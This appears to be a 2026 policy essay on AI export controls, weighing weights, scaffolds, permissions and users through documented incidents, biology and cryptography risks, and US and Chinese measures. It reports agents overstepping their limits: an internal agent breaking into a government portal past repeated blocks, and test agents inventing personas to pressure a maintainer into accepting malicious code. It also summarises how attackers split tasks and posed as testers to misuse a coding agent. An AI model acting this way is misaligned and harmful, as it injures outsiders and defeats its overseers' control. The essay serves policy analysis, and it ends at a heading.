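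The test was still easier than an attack on a real target would be. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and testers had switched off its cyber safeguards. Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for judging an export of weights, but it makes the test a poor guide to what customers of the public service can do. The lack of a security team matters in both cases. On the other hand, the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. At that price, an attacker can afford many failures and can look for companies where nobody is watching at night.

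This gap matters less for a control list than it may seem. A milling machine's positioning accuracy doesn't prove that it can make a quiet propeller, but it does help rank machines by how useful they would be for the job. Ranges rank models in the same way, and Zero Energy separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol more sharply than any count of operations could have. But a range can no longer separate the leading models once they can all solve it. Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones in April 2026, and by December two models were solving a much harder range every time. A legal text that named a particular range would probably have to name a new one within a year.

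Running these tests is also hazardous. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after agents with internet access took action against real people outside the test. It resumed most of its work around the start of October 2026, after restricting internet access, introducing live monitoring and reconsidering how it designs the tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Few AI exporters could run a realistic hacking test as safely as a manufacturer can measure a milling machine on the factory floor. This is another reason, besides the need to keep tests secret, to leave the testing to a few secure laboratories.

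## What incidents with deployed agents show

In a cyber evaluation, the testers choose the tools, decide which safeguards stay on and know who is giving the instructions. In real use, a customer may lie about who they are, or a company may give an agent more access than its job needs. Investigators have documented three cases from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail to ask whether the weights, the scaffold, the permissions or the user mattered most. Only one involved a customer using a commercial product. The other two involved agents running internally, one at a developer and one at a government laboratory.

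### An espionage campaign run through a coding agent

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the attackers got into a handful of them.

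The operators built a scaffold around Claude Code that divided each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a stolen password, and passed them to separate copies of the agent. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told the model that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Most of their tools were open-source penetration testing programs. The operators wrote little new malware and mainly programmed the connections between these tools and the model.

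Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from exploration to attack, using stolen passwords and deciding which data to take. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, the agent spent two to six hours searching a database and sorting the contents by intelligence value, while the person spent five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time in these examples was at most about 14%, but it included the most important decisions.

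The agent also made many mistakes. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic regards these mistakes as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The 80 to 90% figure deserves some caution because Anthropic does not explain how it weighed different kinds of work against each other. Its main evidence of autonomy is the operation's speed, which reached several requests per second. Nobody could have been typing each request at that rate, but ordinary scanning software is fast too, so speed is weak evidence of how much of the judgement came from the model. Anthropic also named no victims and published no technical traces, such as server addresses or code samples, that another security team could have used to check the account.

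By Anthropic's account, the scaffold and the user mattered most. The weights had to be good enough, but the capability required was low by the standard of today's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released later that month, had a time horizon of only two to three hours in METR's tests. The attackers made up for this by using the scaffold to track the whole campaign and giving the model short tasks. A horizon threshold high enough to exclude ordinary office agents in late 2026 would also have excluded the agent in this campaign.

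### A research task that ended in a breach

In the second case, OpenAI's research team asked one of its agents in June 2026 to look into public spending on medicine, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from Australia's national health statistics institute. It then turned to a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the public health insurance scheme.

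The agent found a way to run commands on the server through the portal's public page for requesting reports, without an account or password. It read parts of the program's files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) similarly reported that the agent had accessed public and non-public files but, as far as investigators knew, no personal information.

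The user's request does not explain this breach, since nobody had asked for a break-in. The agent's permissions explain more of it, because the agent had open internet access and lacked the usual safeguards. The model's ability also mattered. The agent reportedly got past repeated blocks (AI Incident Database, *Services Australia*), and a weaker one with the same access would probably have stopped when the portal refused it. Little public information is available about the scaffold, so its contribution is hard to judge.

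OpenAI and the Australian government both responded slowly. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff read the message the next day and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email.

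### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, AISI, the British institute behind the cyber ranges, ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare an existing range with a new one. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents in ten of those runs acted against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

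AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although Mythos 5 sometimes behaved the same way with the correct instructions.

These permissions made the incident possible, but they don't explain the differences between models.

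| Model | Runs | Runs with actions against outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 |

The weights therefore seem to have mattered too. The comparison is rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues later replayed the scenario in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent behaviour in other companies' models.

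A rule based on action-taking capability measures what an agent can do, but AISI's incident depended partly on what the model tended to do when it got stuck. Two agents could get the same score on a hacking test even if one was much more likely to involve a stranger. An export official worried about a hostile buyer might reasonably ignore this tendency, because that buyer would want the attack anyway, but it matters much more when the buyer is honest.

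Mythos 5 is available only by invitation, for defensive security work. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that it lacks the safety classifiers built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. Invited customers may therefore use the model in roughly the condition AISI tested, though presumably for easier tasks and with closer supervision.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents similar to AISI's, in which Claude models gained access to real companies' systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One of the models was an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so a model much less capable than Mythos 5 could also cause such an incident once it had internet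 access.

### Would a control have applied?

An export licence applies to a transfer, and there is no sign in any of the three main cases that a developer sent model weights abroad. The table includes the existing lists and two possible export rules, one for weights above a compute threshold and one for agents above a capability threshold.

| Case | Scale rule for weights | Action rule for agents | Licence under existing lists |
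|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign | No, the group used a service | Only if it covered service access | Not for using the service |
| Medicare breach | No, OpenAI kept the model | No, OpenAI used its own agent | No |
| AISI test | No, if AISI used a service | Only if it covered service access | Probably not |

In the espionage case, the attackers' own scaffold was the item closest to an existing control entry, 4D004. It coordinated attacks and sent commands to compromised machines, which resembles the delivery and "command and control" functions in that entry. But a Chinese group that writes and uses such software in China has no reason to apply for a Western licence. The public-domain exemption would normally cover the open-source tools in the scaffold.

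An end-use control fits the facts better, since the concern was that a foreign state's spies were using the model. But it would have required Anthropic to know who they were, and they were posing as security testers. Anthropic was able to stop them because it controlled the service, and it banned their accounts as it identified them during an investigation of about ten days. No weights were exported in this case, but it gives some support to licensing the weights of the most capable models, because Anthropic could not have cut off the group's access if the group had held a copy. The argument is weaker where the group could switch to an open model of similar ability.

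The Medicare breach is mainly a matter for domestic law. OpenAI's agent sent instructions to an Australian server, but the control lists do not cover intrusion software itself, and nobody in Australia received the model. Prime Minister Albanese asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, also discusses such cases under criminal and privacy law.

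Domestic rules could still be based on either scale or ability. A government could require developers to monitor any model above a compute threshold before connecting it to the internet, or impose the same duty on agents that pass a hacking test. Either rule could have covered OpenAI's internal agent. The hacking test would be easier to justify for a small model that is unusually good at breaking into systems. A duty to report incidents promptly would also have addressed the twelve-week delay, which an export licence could not have done.

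AISI would have been a nearly ideal licence applicant because it was a government laboratory in an allied country, with a legitimate purpose and experienced staff. Officials would almost certainly have approved the transfer. They could have attached conditions, such as restricted internet access or live monitoring, which might have prevented the incident. But AISI had thought its arrangements acceptable, and a licensing officer probably would not have known better.

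All three cases therefore support the view that tools and access matter. They give much less support to putting action-taking capability on an export list, because two of the agents served their owner or an approved tester, and users accessed the third through a service.

### Missing cases and missing totals

These cases come from a small and unrepresentative sample. Companies find incidents in their own records, and what they find depends on how hard they look. Anthropic found three of its four cases in a first search of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests, and the fourth in transcripts of runs with internet access that the search had missed. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). If disclosures rise after a change like that, agents may be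 misbehaving more often, or staff may be reporting more of what they see.

Companies also have mixed motives for disclosing incidents, which are embarrassing but also advertise how capable the product is. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that some commentators wondered whether the incidents disclosed by OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026 were a publicity stunt. This suspicion is less plausible for the AISI test, because a public body was reporting its own failure and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. Government documents also support the account of the Medicare breach. The account of the espionage campaign depends the most on a single company's claims.

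There is also no good count of harmless use. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, and the company found no further cases as serious as the original four. The resulting rate, about one in 2.3 million closely reviewed transcripts, doesn't measure the risk of using an agent, because the transcripts came largely from tests and training, many did not involve hacking, and a model did the reviewing. A regulator would need to know how often customers' agents cause harm at each level of capability, which these figures don't show.

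The largest gap in the public record of incidents concerns open-weight models. Britain's cyber agency has seen attackers use them with penetration-testing scaffolds, but no public account of such an attack is as detailed as Anthropic's, probably in part because people who run a model on their own hardware leave no records with its developer. Documented cases will therefore overrepresent attacks made through a service, where the provider can see the requests, relative to those using downloaded weights, which would be hardest to restrict through export controls.

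In the best-known incident of 2026 involving an open model, the model was used for defence. In July, the American developer OpenAI reported that one of its agents, which ran on a closed model, had escaped a test environment and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face defended itself using GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai whose weights anyone could download, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*.

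## Hazards that lie in the answer itself

The agents in these incidents caused trouble by reaching other people's computers. But the main objection to classifying AI by its ability to act is that some of what governments most want to keep from weapons programmes is information, which a model with no tools can supply in a chat.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its systems had blocked a request for Claude's help in writing a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). A grant application is only text, so the request called for no tools. Such requests are also hard to judge. *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude* (Barmann, 2026) reports that one disrupted project belonged to a foreign military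 laboratory, but Anthropic could not determine whether the research it had disrupted was legitimate (Slashdot, 2026, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons*).

### Information as a controlled item

Export law already treats information as something a person can export. The US dual-use rules define "technology" as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item. The full definition, reproduced in *Technology Definitions* from the Pentagon's technology security agency (DTSA), includes conversations and what a visitor learns by looking at a machine.

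The US list has separate entries for dangerous pathogens and toxins and for the related know-how (Federal Register, 2023). *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of proprietary information on how to produce Nipah virus or ricin. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American who shares such information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office has exported it to Canada, although many transfers to allied countries need no licence.

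These definitions depend on what the information is, regardless of who or what produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* therefore argues that a model's answers can be exports. The Law Reform Institute, a US legal organisation, tested this on models from four leading American developers, with help from an expert who had classified military items for the State Department. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get around safeguards. They did not build anything to check the answers, and they kept the categories secret, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

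Models learn largely from public text, but Just Security disputes that the exemption for published information covers most of their answers. Its best argument is that a model can combine scattered facts into something nobody has published. It also argues that an answer written for one user is not a publication.

### Who exports an answer?

Under the US dual-use rules, the exporter is the person in the United States who has the authority to decide on and control sending an item abroad. If a user in a restricted country asks an American chat service for controlled design data, the user is the recipient. Just Security concludes that the developer is the exporter if it also runs the service. Civil penalties don't depend on intent, so the developer could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

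The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) took a different view of cloud computing, advising that a provider is not the exporter when a foreign customer exports data produced on the provider's computers, because the customer gets the main benefit. A customer outside the United States can't be the exporter either, so applying this advice to AI could leave an export with no exporter. But the cloud customers were processing their own data, and the provider could not see what they were running. An AI developer trains the model that writes the answer and can make it refuse, so Just Security's view seems to fit a chat service better.

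The 2009 opinion also describes a control under which Americans need a licence for any service they know will directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons, even if they export nothing. As with other end-use controls, the difficulty is knowing what an anonymous user intends.

Classifying each answer would be impractical because an expert can take hours to classify one piece of technical information, and the result may depend on the reader's nationality and location, which users can misstate. Licensing access to the whole model is simpler, and the US government tried this with two Anthropic models in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one reading of that action is that officials were concerned about the models' offensive outputs and were not claiming authority over AI models in general.

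American free-speech law may limit both approaches. Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects text generated by language models, though not model weights. They also regard restrictions on service access or on the open release of models as prior restraint, which is when the government blocks speech in advance.

Controls on information can also make it harder to identify dangerous models. Many leading biosecurity experts are not US citizens, so showing them a model's answers may require a licence. Bloomfield and colleagues note that a licence can take a month or more, while developers often want to finish testing within weeks. They propose exceptions for approved testers but also see a benefit in the rules, since a developer that might be liable for its model's answers has a reason to test them.

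### The biology trial

The best public evidence on how much AI helps beginners in a laboratory is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off.

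The participants had five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus used for the experiment. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

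The groups did not differ significantly on any single task either. The clearest sign of a benefit from AI was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others (P = 0.059). The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner and tended to get further through the steps of the other tasks.

The trial can't show that AI made no difference, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models may have slightly hindered beginners or more than doubled their success, but a tenfold improvement is very unlikely.

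The reasons for the weak effect matter more for judging later models than the average effect does. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the beginners presumably could not spot the errors. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because techniques such as keeping cells free of contamination are easier to learn by watching. Better text alone may not help much with such techniques.

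The trial also provides little evidence about skilled users. A trained biologist who is missing one step could gain much more from a correct answer than a beginner who struggles with every step. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

### What developers concluded in 2026

Anthropic was more concerned in its 2026 assessments than the trial might suggest. It uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expertise that limits the development of new weapons.

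In June, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers (Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*). In September, it reached the same conclusion about the thresholds for Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty (Anthropic's *System Card*, 2026). In November, it judged that Mythos 5.2 was still below CB-2. Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

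These judgments are compatible with the trial, because the models were about a year newer and a person can get meaningful help without finishing the whole task. But the company that sells the models made them, and the trial shows why strong results on written tests may not carry over to a laboratory.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Fable and Mythos as one underlying model with different biology and cybersecurity safeguards, which let Anthropic offer it to different customers. Testing both in the same scaffold would not show an export official why one needed more control, unless the test included questions that Fable is trained or filtered not to answer.

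The safeguards also block legitimate work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but still barred dual-use work in areas such as virology and toxicology. An export rule based on dangerous answers would have the same trouble separating medical research from weapons research.

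### Small models that design biology

Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences and produce new ones, much as a language model produces text, though they can't hold a conversation. A researcher might use one to design an enzyme or a better vaccine, but the same methods could help a skilled person alter a toxin or virus.

Such a model can be useful with little training compute because its job is narrow. DNA has only four letters, and the model needs no knowledge of law, history or programming. A model about the size of Evo, a DNA model released in 2024, might have 7 billion parameters and be trained on 300 billion letters of DNA. With one token per letter, the usual formula gives 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^11), or about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. That is roughly an eighth of the old US reporting threshold for biological models and about one eight-thousandth of the general threshold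 of 10^26.

Action tests would miss this model too, because it would fail every office task on OSWorld and have no meaningful time horizon. Its output could still be the valuable part of a weapons project. DNA suppliers can check orders against known dangerous sequences, but a newly designed sequence may not resemble anything on their lists. Bloomfield and colleagues mention research that exposed weaknesses of this kind in DNA screening and helped fix them.

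Lowering the compute threshold further would also catch many harmless research models. A better parameter would be what the model has learned to design, such as changes that make a listed virus more infectious. Training data could provide evidence of this, as in SIPRI's approach to military models. Evo's developers, for example, left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. But as with Kimi K3.1 Pro, a recipient with the weights could later train the model on those genomes.

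A small, specialised model also needs a skilled user to ask for the right property and test the result. A general agent could do some of this work by running the model and comparing the designs it suggests. If a rule assesses each system separately, regulators might therefore clear both and overlook what the two could do together.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

In cryptography, the dangerous output can be a piece of mathematics. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. The flaws are mathematical, so fixing a programming error won't remove them.

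The companies did not name any algorithm, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, were unaffected. Both had planned to move to those standards several years from now, but they now intend to finish the move in the first half of 2027.

US agencies had already issued warnings on 2 December that seemed to conflict. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information" but, in a joint statement with two other federal bodies, found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true, since a serious weakness may take time to exploit.

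The companies did not explain how much of the work the models did on their own. More is known about an earlier case. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. They also found a better attack on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The model completed the HAWK research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

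A rule based on long tasks might therefore have covered the model that did the research, but it would not have covered the result, which a person could email to someone with no AI. Existing lists may already cover such an email. They include equipment designed to break encryption (entry 5A004) and related know-how, and an unpublished attack could count as know-how required for that equipment. As with model weights, however, publishing the attack would generally take it outside the dual-use controls.

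Secrecy also has limits because somebody else may find the same weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledged that laboratories outside the United States also do this research. Withholding the methods mainly gives users time to change their systems.

### Why action still matters

Supporters of an action-based rule can reply that carrying out a plan is often harder than knowing it. The biology trial supports this claim. Every participant had internet access, yet 144 of the 153 did not complete the core tasks. A system that could do the work would remove a much larger obstacle than one that only explained it.

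But common agent tests measure work on computers, and the hardest parts of the trial were at the laboratory bench. An agent might help more with jobs that the trial left out, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how Anthropic has tested models on tasks of this kind, including designing sequences, drafting matching laboratory protocols and completing realistic steps to acquire a pathogen. An agent connected to automated laboratory equipment could also do some of the bench work. A general time horizon would not measure that ability, so a rule for biology would need its own test.

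Some cryptographic attacks are much easier to use than others once they are known. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) reports that the attack on a weaker version of HAWK runs in a few hours, and that anyone can check it by running the code. Someone with such code may not need to understand the mathematics. But a small improvement to an attack that still needs an impossible amount of computing is almost useless to an intruder. Even with a practical attack, the intruder may have to intercept the right messages or get a computer to accept a forged signature, and an agent good at breaking into networks could help with both.

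## What the United States and China did in 2026

The United States and China both acted before there was a settled way to measure these hazards. In June 2026 the United States restricted access to two named Anthropic models by letter, without publishing a threshold. In October China proposed a long list of thresholds, including a separate one for agents based on how many steps they plan and how many tools they use. The American letter mainly affected service access, which the Chinese draft leaves almost entirely unrestricted.

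### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the general public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the directive three days later and had to disable both models abruptly.

The directive was an "is informed" letter, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports, whether or not the item is on the published list that exporters normally check. The bureau does not have to publish a rule or invite comments first. Cyber Security News reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and that it required Anthropic to get an individual licence before sharing either model with any foreign national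 anywhere in the world.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, part of an end-use control aimed at foreign military intelligence, which concerns who might obtain the technology rather than the technology itself. Neither sets a threshold for training compute or capability.

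The letter also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, under the deemed export rule. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a specific frontier model on national security grounds. The law firm advised companies to look beyond direct logins, because a sales platform or an autonomous agent might be sending requests to a controlled model without the user knowing. If a French company ran its own scaffold on its own servers but called Fable 5 for every decision, its agent would have stopped working that evening. A control on a model can therefore disable agents built by others, as long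 as the model's developer has not released the weights.

It is less clear whether a provider exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt and receives a reply, a question raised in an essay in the Harvard Law Review. The bureau's older advice on cloud computing suggests that it does not. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, points out that the regulations were written for discrete transfers of an identifiable item and are an awkward fit for a model that answers requests in real time. Anthropic complied at once, and the episode did not settle the question.

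### The dispute and the settlement

According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security but gave no details. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it.

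Anthropic disputed that the result was dangerous, though it did not deny that the technique worked. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that no developer can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling models over a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

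Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave Congress a different account. Asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global reports that when members pressed him on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within NIST.

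A third explanation is that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. Hoefer notes that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. If the account is true, Anthropic's comparison of individual vulnerabilities did not address the officials' concern, because distillation could copy skills that the weaker models did not have.

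The US government relaxed the restriction in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that safeguards were good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic then restored access for some American organisations. On 30 June a second letter withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including for foreign nationals in the United States, according to Cyber Security News (2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Fable 5 was back online worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

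During those 18 days Anthropic trained a new safety classifier. It stopped the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that government testers at CAISI evaluated both the new safeguards and those in place when the restriction began, and found them extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also announced four commitments:

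- to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
- to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

It is unclear whether any of these was a condition for lifting the restriction. The public terms include no capability score or compute limit, so another developer could not use them to tell whether its next model would need a licence. It also might not receive a formal letter. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI was asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

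### Added risk or capability alone

Hoefer sees two possible theories behind the restriction. Under an incremental-risk approach, the government asks whether a model materially expands what an adversary could already do with other tools. Under a capability-based approach, a sensitive capability is enough to justify control, even if other models have it too. Suppose three downloadable models can already write working exploits for a certain class of flaw, and a new model can do the same. Only the capability-based approach would control the new model.

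The incremental approach has a long history in export control. The Wassenaar criteria include whether an item is available from non-member states, because withholding something that is widely sold mainly hurts the exporter. Anthropic made the same kind of argument in defence of Fable 5. It is also taking this approach in a proposed scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it.

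The main argument for the capability-based approach is that nobody can take back a capability after it has spread. A government that waits for proof that a model is uniquely dangerous may get the proof too late. Hoefer adds that this approach is much easier to administer. An official can test one model for a capability, but judging what the model adds requires up-to-date knowledge of every comparable model. He expects this convenience to push agencies towards the broader approach, whether or not it is the better one.

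Irreversibility is a strong argument for restricting model weights but a much weaker one for restricting service access. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide on the day it received the letter, which it could not have done if foreign customers had held copies. Service access still carries some permanent risk, since a user can keep an exploit or train another model on the answers. But a provider that logs requests can notice such use and stop it, so the government can wait for better evidence before restricting a service.

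The incremental approach also gives different results for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even though they share the same weights. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model, so it adds something that an adversary could not get elsewhere. Fable 5 adds little as long as its safeguards hold. The weaker models' success with the Amazon vulnerabilities shows that this particular jailbreak did not release the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart, but it does not rule out that another jailbreak could.

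A consistent incremental rule would therefore have required testing Mythos 5 without safeguards, testing how well Fable 5's safeguards resisted attack, and comparing both results with what was freely available. The rule would also have needed frequent review, since AISI found that open models matched the hacking ability of closed ones after about four to seven months. CAISI already tests leading models before release, with and without safeguards, but as Hoefer observes, there is no published standard for which results lead to which restrictions.

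### China's draft catalogue

China's draft includes published standards, which the American letter lacked. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48 of 2026). Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The draft would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, for which exporters would need a licence.

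The catalogue is legally separate from China's dual-use controls and rests on the Foreign Trade Law and rules for trade in technology. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists it as one of three main documents that set out what China controls, alongside two dual-use lists. Those two lists fall under the *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls*, which CSET has translated. Under that regulation, the commerce ministry decides which technologies are dual-use and which countries and end users may receive them.

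When the ministries added battery manufacturing to the catalogue in July 2025, CSET took it as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in that field. The 2026 draft lists AI agents together with polysilicon plants that produce at least 30,000 tonnes a year on a single line. An entry can therefore protect a commercial lead, a security interest or both. Listing an agent in the catalogue does not make it a dual-use item under Chinese law. Foreign regulators could still copy the draft's thresholds into a dual-use list, but for a different purpose.

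The ministry gave mostly security reasons for the AI entries. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that officials want to keep AI safe and controllable and to prevent attacks on sensitive systems such as information infrastructure. They also described the revision as routine and said it did not target any country.

The public could comment until 15 November. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed, and no final version appears to have been published by early December. Exporters may have no time to prepare for the final version, since the July 2025 revision took effect on the day it was published, according to MOFCOM's *Announcement on the Adjustment of the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited and Restricted* (2025).

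One part of the new system, a registration requirement, took effect on 16 October. Companies must now register before they export any of the 40 technologies, including under deals already in progress on that date. They must state the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. Registration gives officials a record of who is sending what abroad before they decide which exports need permission.

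### Three tests for models

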